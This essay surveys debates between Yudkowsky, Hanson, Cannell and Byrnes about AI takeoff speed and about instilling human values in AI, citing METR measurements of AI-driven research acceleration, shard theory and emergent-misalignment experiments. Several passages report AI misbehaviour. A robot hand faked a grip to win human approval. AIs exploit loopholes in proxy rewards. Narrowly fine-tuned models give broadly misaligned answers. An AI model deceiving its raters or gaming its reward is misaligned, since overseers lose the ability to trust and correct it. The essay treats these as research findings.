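Cannell's argument about software depends on the brain being a good design. Evolution has explored circuits for intelligence for hundreds of millions of years, and separate lineages repeatedly evolved similar solutions. AI researchers then arrived at them too, with neural networks. So Cannell thinks it unlikely that there is a radically better design to find.

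Yudkowsky thinks the brain leaves enormous room for improvement. He has estimated that it computes half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows, and argued that a machine that can do a billion sequential steps per second can take shortcuts that slow neurons cannot. Cannell answered that getting near that limit would require reversible computers, an exotic technology that would have to be much larger, slower or less reliable. He added that the AI systems that have succeeded run on massively parallel chips, and that brains are also massively parallel.

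One reader of the essay returned to the comparison with chimpanzees. If animal brains are also efficient, then efficiency didn't stop humans from far surpassing other animals, and it can't rule out another leap. If animal brains aren't efficient, someone has to explain why human brains are. Cannell could adopt Hanson's answer that culture made the difference, but his argument would then depend on culture rather than on the brain's efficiency.

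### Byrnes gets to foom from a learned cortex

Byrnes sees the cortex much as Cannell does, but his conclusions are closer to Yudkowsky's. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that the cortex's learning algorithm is simple enough to fit in the genome, yet was enough for people to invent farming, science and rockets. Nobody knows how this algorithm works. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" still to be discovered, and that large language models (LLMs) don't have it. He expects somebody to find it in 5 to 25 years, though he treats those numbers as rough.

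What he expects next is much more unusual:

- Training a human-level AI from scratch would take about a thousandth of the computing power that went into GPT-4, so tens of thousands of groups around the world could do it.
- Getting from a system that seems irrelevant to AGI to superintelligence, which outthinks people in essentially every field, would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. The scenario *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years for the same gap.
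- This would take two years at most, and a single training run might cover the whole distance.

Byrnes expects so little work at the end because he thinks brains don't rely on the kind of imitation that LLMs do. An LLM becomes useful quickly by imitating human text, but it is unclear how to take it far beyond what people know. A brain-like system has to work things out for itself, as children in Nicaragua did when they created a new sign language without a grammatical language to copy. He compares such a system to AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Most of the effort went into reaching the level of a skilled human, and going far past it took little more than further training. Byrnes gives self-improvement less weight than Yudkowsky does because he thinks most of the jump will already have happened by the time an AI is excellent at AI research.

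A commenter on Byrnes's essay doubted that the new design would arrive almost complete. The commenter expected people to build weaker versions first, combine them with LLMs, add as much imitation as helped, and run them on the biggest clusters available. Such a system could automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. The commenter added that computers took many years to pass through the human range at chess and Go. The inefficiency of early versions seems a good answer to the essay's question of what could hold progress back once a brain-like system was doing impressive things. Byrnes had said he couldn't see a candidate.

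Cannell and Byrnes disagree about how much computing power human-level AI needs. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and a thousandth of that, 2 × 10²², is 50 to 5,000 times less than Cannell's estimate for a human-level AI. Cannell thinks deep learning has already rediscovered the brain's kind of algorithm and Byrnes thinks it hasn't, but both views are compatible with a cortex that learns its abilities.

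| Person | View of the brain | Extra premise | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Evolved mechanisms, plus something more general that chimpanzees lack | Large architectural insights remain, and human thinking is far from the best possible | A fast, local jump through self-improvement |
| Hanson | Humans succeed through culture and a great deal of mental content | Most innovations are small, and many teams contribute them | Broad progress with no team far ahead |
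| Cannell | Universal learner | Deep learning already uses the brain's kind of algorithm, and the brain is efficient | AGI perhaps soon and suddenly, but a leap within days unlikely |
| Byrnes | A cortex that learns from scratch, steered by innate circuits | LLMs lack the brain's algorithm, which is simple and cheap to run | A new kind of AI in 5 to 25 years, then superintelligence within two |

Massive modularity doesn't imply a particular forecast either. Even if evolution built the human mind one module at a time, a learning system may acquire the same abilities in another way, as language models already have with many of them.

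### How the forecasts have fared

Hanson's predictions about computing power have held up better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky had suggested that, with the right algorithms, a human-level mind could run on a 2008 home computer. Progress has instead depended on running fairly simple methods on vastly more hardware, and no small group with a brilliant idea has emerged yet.

Hanson did worse on where the content would come from. LLMs learned theirs from text rather than having it entered by hand. A single architecture, the transformer, works for language, images and much else, which is more than one would expect if architecture mattered as little as he thought. Yudkowsky was surprised too, and has admitted that deep learning generalised sooner than he had argued it would.

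Other parts of the debate are hard to judge. Hanson expected AI teams to trade mental content with each other, and Yudkowsky expected this to be very difficult. Developers now train models on other models' outputs, and they can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their connection strengths, but merging works best when both networks began from the same starting point. One can likewise attribute the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 to many small advances or to using more computing power on one old idea.

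The evidence from 2026 bears more directly on foom, because researchers can now measure how much AI speeds up AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers. Models did less well on tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff got little value from the new evaluations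 that models designed.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports a wide range for this estimate, from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own work probably explained most of the speedup, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR thought much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

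A doubled pace of progress need not lead to an intelligence explosion. For progress to keep accelerating by itself, better models must add research labour, that labour must produce more research even when computing for experiments is scarce, and the research must produce better models. If each gain in ability leads to a further gain *r* times as large, the gains grow when *r* is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. He thinks a shortage of computing could still slow progress later.

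Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists the company's two thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

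AI also seems weaker at inventing new methods than at carrying out known ones. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after experiments costing thousands of dollars. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly found acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and so supply a training signal.

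So far, AI progress looks more like what Hanson and Cannell described than what Yudkowsky described in 2008, since several companies are advancing together over months and years with enormous amounts of hardware. But progress is also much faster than "many small innovations" might suggest, and the self-improvement that Yudkowsky emphasised has apparently begun to contribute. The evidence against a small team taking over within weeks is much stronger than the evidence against a very fast rise across the industry.

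Byrnes's main forecast is hard to test in this way because it concerns a kind of AI that nobody has built. His expectations of LLMs have not held up well. In 2025 he thought they would remain research aids comparable to a search engine or a code editor, which is hard to reconcile with what METR found at Anthropic. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), he conceded that their abilities would probably have surprised him and withdrew his earlier prediction that they would "plateau". He still thinks they struggle in areas that no human has explored. Owen and Bye's result gives this view some support, but mathematics gives it less. *Foom & Doom 1* used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that people can fail to solve for a very long time despite large rewards, and AI helped produce a proof in November 2026.

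Some investors share his belief that the brain has an algorithm worth finding. Flourish, a startup looking for the brain's core algorithm, reportedly raised $500 million from backers including Jeff Bezos (Deutscher, 2026, *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*). Investing in Flourish assumes that the brain is a universal learner, and also Byrnes's extra premise that current deep learning is missing something important. But a company with that much money is very different from the obscure researchers with toy models whom Byrnes expects to get there first.

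## What does each view imply for giving an AI human values?

If human values depend on elaborate evolved machinery, an AI without that machinery won't acquire them, however well people treat it. Yudkowsky drew this conclusion in 2008. If people instead learn their values from experience, the right experience might be enough for an AI too, which is roughly what Cannell concluded in 2015. Later writers mostly took positions in between and argued about how innate rewards and learned concepts fit together.

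### The lever and the machinery

In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that all people have nearly the same mental machinery. A complex adaptation needs many genes working together, and selection doesn't favour a gene that depends on others until those others are common. Suppose an adaptation needs six genes, each at a frequency of 10 per cent. The chance of getting all six is one in a million, so the genes bring almost no advantage and don't spread. They have to become nearly universal one after another, so by the time an adaptation is complex, everybody has it. He allowed one exception, for differences between the sexes.

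Readers objected that selection can preserve variety when a trait is advantageous only while it is rare, and that a gene can start to spread when only a fifth of the population has the gene it depends on. So the rule has more exceptions than Yudkowsky allowed. But his argument about AI depends mostly on a weaker claim, that people overlook machinery everyone shares. They don't check whether a stranger is capable of joy, just as they don't check a room for oxygen before walking in.

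*Detached Lever Fallacy*, from the same year, applies this to raising an AI. The title comes from a television story in which a captain pulls a control lever out of an alien ship, moves it to his own, and gains the aliens' power to pass through asteroids. A real lever would do nothing without the machinery behind it, and Yudkowsky thought the same was true of kind parenting. Citing Tooby and Cosmides, he argued that children respond to kindness with kindness because evolved machinery makes them do so, and that a fish would get nothing from a Mormon upbringing. This machinery doesn't always make children copy what they experience. Children who grow up hearing a mixture of languages without a proper grammar will produce a language that has one. An AI that only wants to make paperclips would still want only that after a loving childhood.

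He added that a conditional response takes more machinery than an unconditional one. An animal that grows thick fur when it gets cold needs everything that a permanently furry animal needs, plus a way of sensing cold. He therefore thought it would be easier to program an AI to be nice than to program one to become nice if its parents are kind. One reader replied that general abilities are an exception. A program that multiplies any two numbers is simpler than one that multiplies any two except 6 and 13. If an AI is a general learner, its sensitivity to its surroundings comes with the learning algorithm, so nobody has to write each response separately. This doesn't settle whether the AI would respond to kindness by becoming kind.

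Hanson asked Yudkowsky whether they could at least agree that what a grown AI is like would depend on the environment in which it was raised. Yudkowsky agreed, but said the effect of that environment would depend on how the programmers had designed the young AI to respond to it. People who believe in universal learning can accept that answer, but they disagree with Yudkowsky about how much the programmers have to supply before the AI can learn the rest from its upbringing.

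### Cannell's schools for AIs

Cannell thought designers would have to build in very little. In his view, a universal learner trained on images becomes a visual system, and one trained on the world in something like a human body becomes something like a human mind. He expected AGI to end up fairly close to human minds by default, because similar algorithms would be learning from similar data. He therefore saw controlling the training as the natural way to control the outcome.

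He proposed to educate AIs in virtual worlds. New designs would start in low-tech worlds without computers, and those that behaved well would move to high-tech worlds and eventually to the real one. Monitors would record their thoughts in searchable logs. The AI must not know that it is in a simulation, which is hard to ensure now that models often recognise tests.

Cannell's claim that data is "all that matters" is stronger than his own theory supports. His universal learner starts with a utility function, and teaching can only work with what the learner finds rewarding. He also said that value learning was still unsolved, and suggested studying how people acquire their values to improve methods such as inverse reinforcement learning, which infers someone's goals from their behaviour.

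### How a child comes to value juice

In 2022, the AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published shard theory, an attempt to describe how people acquire values. They assumed, following Byrnes, that most of the brain learns from scratch, and argued that genes therefore cannot directly give people most of their values.

Turner's argument for this starts with an AI that is supposed to value trees. The trained network may well contain a concept of a tree, but nobody can write code before training to find it, because nobody knows where or in what form it will appear. The same problem applies to the genome and the concept of death, so the genome cannot specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening. Turner called this information inaccessibility. Sensory signals, however, arrive at predictable places, so a genetically specified circuit could, for example,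 take input from the retina and give a reward at the sight of a cute face.

One possible solution is that concepts form in roughly the same place in everybody, so a circuit could detect them by location. Turner answered that people blind from birth have brains that are laid out very differently and still care about other people. He put the chance that the genome directly accesses several interesting kinds of thought at about 3 per cent.

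Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who comes to value juice:

1. An innate circuit gives a reward when the baby is hungry and the taste buds detect sugar. The baby happens to sip some apple juice, and the reward strengthens whatever mental activity led to the sip.
2. The baby develops a simple habit of reaching for a juice pouch in the middle of its view.
3. The brain is also learning to predict what it will sense next, and this gives the baby a model of the room. One day the baby turns round, sees the juice that it remembered was there, and drinks it. The reward strengthens turning round when there is juice behind.
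4. After many such episodes, the habits become tied to the learned concept of juice. Once the baby can plan, they favour plans that it expects to end in drinking juice.

The result is a shard, a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts. Pope and Turner stress that this shard steers decisions toward juice rather than reward, because thoughts about the reward circuit played no part in getting the juice and so were not strengthened. They think this is why most people don't want a wire in the brain that stimulates their reward circuits directly, even though they can predict how good it would feel. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied that people hijack their own rewards all the time, for instance with drugs, and that the theory has to explain addicts as well as abstainers.

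Shards are supposed to be strongest in situations like those that formed them. Most people would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few give the same amount of money to save one far away. On this account, a child in view activates the shard more strongly because the rewards for helping children mostly came face to face. This explanation is plausible but after the fact, and Pope and Turner admitted gaps. For example, they did not know how the brain calculates the penalty when someone feels embarrassed about a drunken text message.

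Turner drew a fairly hopeful lesson for AI. Humans are the only known general intelligences with human-compatible values, so if rewards produced those values, researchers should work out which rewards would produce them in an AI. A critic thought this was too close to training on human feedback and would share its faults. In one case of such training, a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be gripping the object, and people rewarded it. Learning from one another's approval mostly works for people because they live among equals who can detect deception, but a much more powerful AI would not live among equals. Turner answered that rewarding a deceptive result doesn't necessarily strengthen an intention to deceive, because the effect depends on what the AI was thinking when it got the reward, which developers would then need to know.

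### Heritable values

Miller's main objection was that shard theory is close to a blank-slate theory and conflicts with genetics. A 2015 review combined 2,748 twin studies of 17,804 traits and found an average heritability of 0.49, while growing up in the same family usually made almost no difference. Political, religious and moral attitudes are moderately heritable too. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. Miller argued that genetic influence should instead fade with age if genes only set up a few simple rewards before birth and experience shaped everything else.

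Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait across a population that is associated with genetic differences, and it reveals little about how genes have their effect. The number of feet a person has is barely heritable, since most people with fewer than two lost one through accident or illness, yet genes build feet. High heritability likewise doesn't show that genes wire a value into the brain directly. Turner gave the example of mathematical ability, which is heritable even though evolution is unlikely to have built a circuit for mathematics. Genes could instead affect how fast or how well certain brain regions learn.

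Byrnes had a similar answer for values. People may differ genetically in what they find rewarding, and it can take decades to find the ideas and ways of life that suit them. A child born with a leaning towards authoritarianism who hears no authoritarian arguments growing up will not be authoritarian at that age, but may well become so as an adult. That would make the heritability of values rise with age. Pope said he expected genes to explain about half the variation in values, and that shard theory was about how they do it.

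Miller also argued that if genes couldn't build a value because they can't "scan" the finished version, they couldn't build a spine either. But Turner's point was about connecting an innate circuit to a concept that doesn't exist until someone learns it, and building a spine doesn't require that. So Miller's evidence rules out a crude blank slate but is compatible with a cortex that learns from scratch.

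His evidence is a stronger objection to the idea of giving an AI good values by bringing it up well. Byrnes accepts that, within the normal range of parenting, parents have very little effect on what their children are like as adults. He thinks this is because parents control so few of a child's rewards. A child who enjoys defiance gets a small reward for every defiant thought, perhaps hundreds of times a day, while a parent can only withhold dessert now and then. AI developers have more control than parents because they write the reward function themselves, but they don't know what to put in it.

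### The reward function as the hard part

Byrnes's introductory series on the safety of brain-like AGI, revised in 2026, describes a brain with a learned cortex and a rich set of innate drives. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he says that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from a reward function centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem. One of his arguments is that learning systems don't develop a concern for others out of nowhere. With its rewards permanently set to zero, DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero would make random moves forever. Researchers have also found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting and sociability.

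Pope and Turner called the innate reward circuitry crude. Byrnes thinks it is intricate, though far simpler than the adult desires that develop from it. He guesses that describing the circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. For example, genes that influence what people find beautiful could lead someone to like the Charles River without a gene specifically for liking it.

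Byrnes still has to explain how innate drives attach to learned concepts, which *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) calls the "symbol grounding problem". The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone has given probably the clearest account of Byrnes's solution, in the interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in December 2025. Suppose the brainstem makes a person flinch when something small and dark scuttles towards them. Another part of the brain, perhaps in the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch a moment in advance, and can use anything in the person's model of the world to predict it. The neurons that represent spiders predict the flinch well, so they become connected to it, without the genome having to specify where the concept of a spider would be. After that, hearing that there is a spider on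 their back is enough to make the person flinch.

*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone's essay in Asterisk, says the brain may contain hundreds or thousands of these predictors, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors. It cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if most of the detail that evolved is in the drives and the cortex is a fairly uniform learner. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different parts of a learning centre, which also suggests many separate teaching signals. This evidence fits the theory but doesn't test its details, and Marblestone describes the theory as speculative.

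This mechanism avoids Turner's difficulty because a learning process finds the concept after the concept has formed. Critics of Turner had proposed similar mechanisms. For example, a newly hatched chick follows any large moving thing nearby, which is enough for it to become attached to its mother. Turner replied that such cases rely on things the senses can detect directly, and that he couldn't think of a signal crude enough to be innate yet reliable enough to explain why people care so much about punishing cheats. Byrnes's theory doesn't have a worked-out explanation of every social instinct either.

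If Byrnes is right, Yudkowsky's hidden machinery exists, but most of it is in the reward function, so that is where the difficulty for AI lies. A developer can easily reward an AI for tasting sugar, because a simple sensor can detect it. Rewarding it for making people's lives go better would require code that can recognise a good life in a model of the world that the AI hasn't yet learned. The AI could exploit any difference between a rough substitute and what the developer wanted, and an AI that is good at finding clever solutions will also be good at finding loopholes.

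Reading the AI's thoughts and rewarding the right ones would help, but Byrnes doubts that people could keep up. The AI's model would have millions of unlabelled entries and would keep changing as it learned, and a less careful competitor wouldn't stop to check. Marblestone is more hopeful that the brain's social drives could serve as a guide, but he warns that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not apply to a superintelligence.

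### The dispute over 7.5 megabytes

Yudkowsky and the writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander discussed the same question in a 2023 dialogue. A child whose parents punish stealing might learn not to steal, or might only learn not to get caught. Alexander asked whether an engineer could build a network with the brain's structure, give it a child's experience, and get the first result as often as people do.

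Yudkowsky argued that current methods would not give an AI human values. In his account, evolution found a simple way to build a social animal within the 7.5 megabytes of the genome that he estimated wire the brain. Human brains already predicted other people by pretending to be them, so a small change was enough to make people feel some of what they imagined others feeling, as when they wince at seeing someone drop a rock on his own foot. He said that gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors, searches in a completely different way and would not produce anything like "an evolved human with 7.5MB of brain-wiring information and a childhood".

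Several readers thought he had answered a different question. Alexander was suggesting that engineers would write the 7.5 megabytes, as they already write a network's architecture, learning rules and rewards, rather than leave gradient descent to discover them. Gradient descent would only have to do the learning that happens in childhood. Byrnes agreed, and said that the brain's 7.5 megabytes were more or less the same kind of thing AI researchers put in their code. Once that code exists, it doesn't matter whether evolution or an engineer produced it.

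The readers were right about what is possible in principle. Yudkowsky's pessimism is still partly justified in practice, because nobody knows what the code contains. The exact figure matters very little, since the task is still unsolved at 7.5 megabytes and would still be small compared with modern software at 75.

### What language models add

Language models can write convincingly as a sullen teenager, though nobody programmed them to. Yudkowsky had assumed that any humanlike response in an AI would need explicit programming, and had asked whether programmers were really going to write a sullen teenager's reactions line by line. Training on human text taught the models something about how different kinds of people behave, which raises the question of whether a small adjustment in later training can use that knowledge to shape their behavior.

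Experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour in unrelated areas. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security holes. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), such a model may then give misaligned answers to general questions unrelated to code, on subjects like power, harm and society. When the users in the training examples said they wanted the insecure code for a security class, the broad change didn't appear. Later researchers got similar effects by training models on bad medical advice and on recommendations of extreme sports. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent.

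Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible, and developers could often avoid the problem by stopping training earlier.

Where emergent misalignment does occur, the narrow training data contain no opinions about power or society, so the breadth of the change has to come from something the model already had. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. The researchers used a model's internal activity before the narrow training to predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This worked even with the version of the model that had only learned to predict text. The Llama experiment offers similar evidence. Researchers found a direction in the original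 model's activity that corresponded to honesty and pushed the misaligned model's activity along it. The misalignment rate fell to between 21 and 24 per cent, which suggests that the training had not destroyed the model's representation of honesty.

It seems reasonable to infer that pretraining on human text supplies some of the machinery that Yudkowsky thought an AI would lack, though these researchers did not set out to test this. If the inference is right, Yudkowsky was correct that a lever needs machinery, but wrong that somebody would have to build the machinery by hand. Cannell was correct that data could supply it. But he also called control over training a straightforward way to control the outcome, and a developer whose model picks up bad politics from training on bad code does not have that kind of control.

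The machinery does not make a model safe either. Human text describes cruelty and deceit as fully as it describes kindness, so a model that has learned how kind people talk may also have learned how cruel and deceitful people think. These experiments pushed models in the wrong direction with very little effort.

Byrnes would say that this evidence doesn't apply to brain-like AI. He attributes both the abilities and the relatively good behaviour of language models to imitation. A brain-like AI would learn by pursuing rewards, so it wouldn't get its motives from text in the same way. It could read every book about kindness and use them only to predict what kind people will do.
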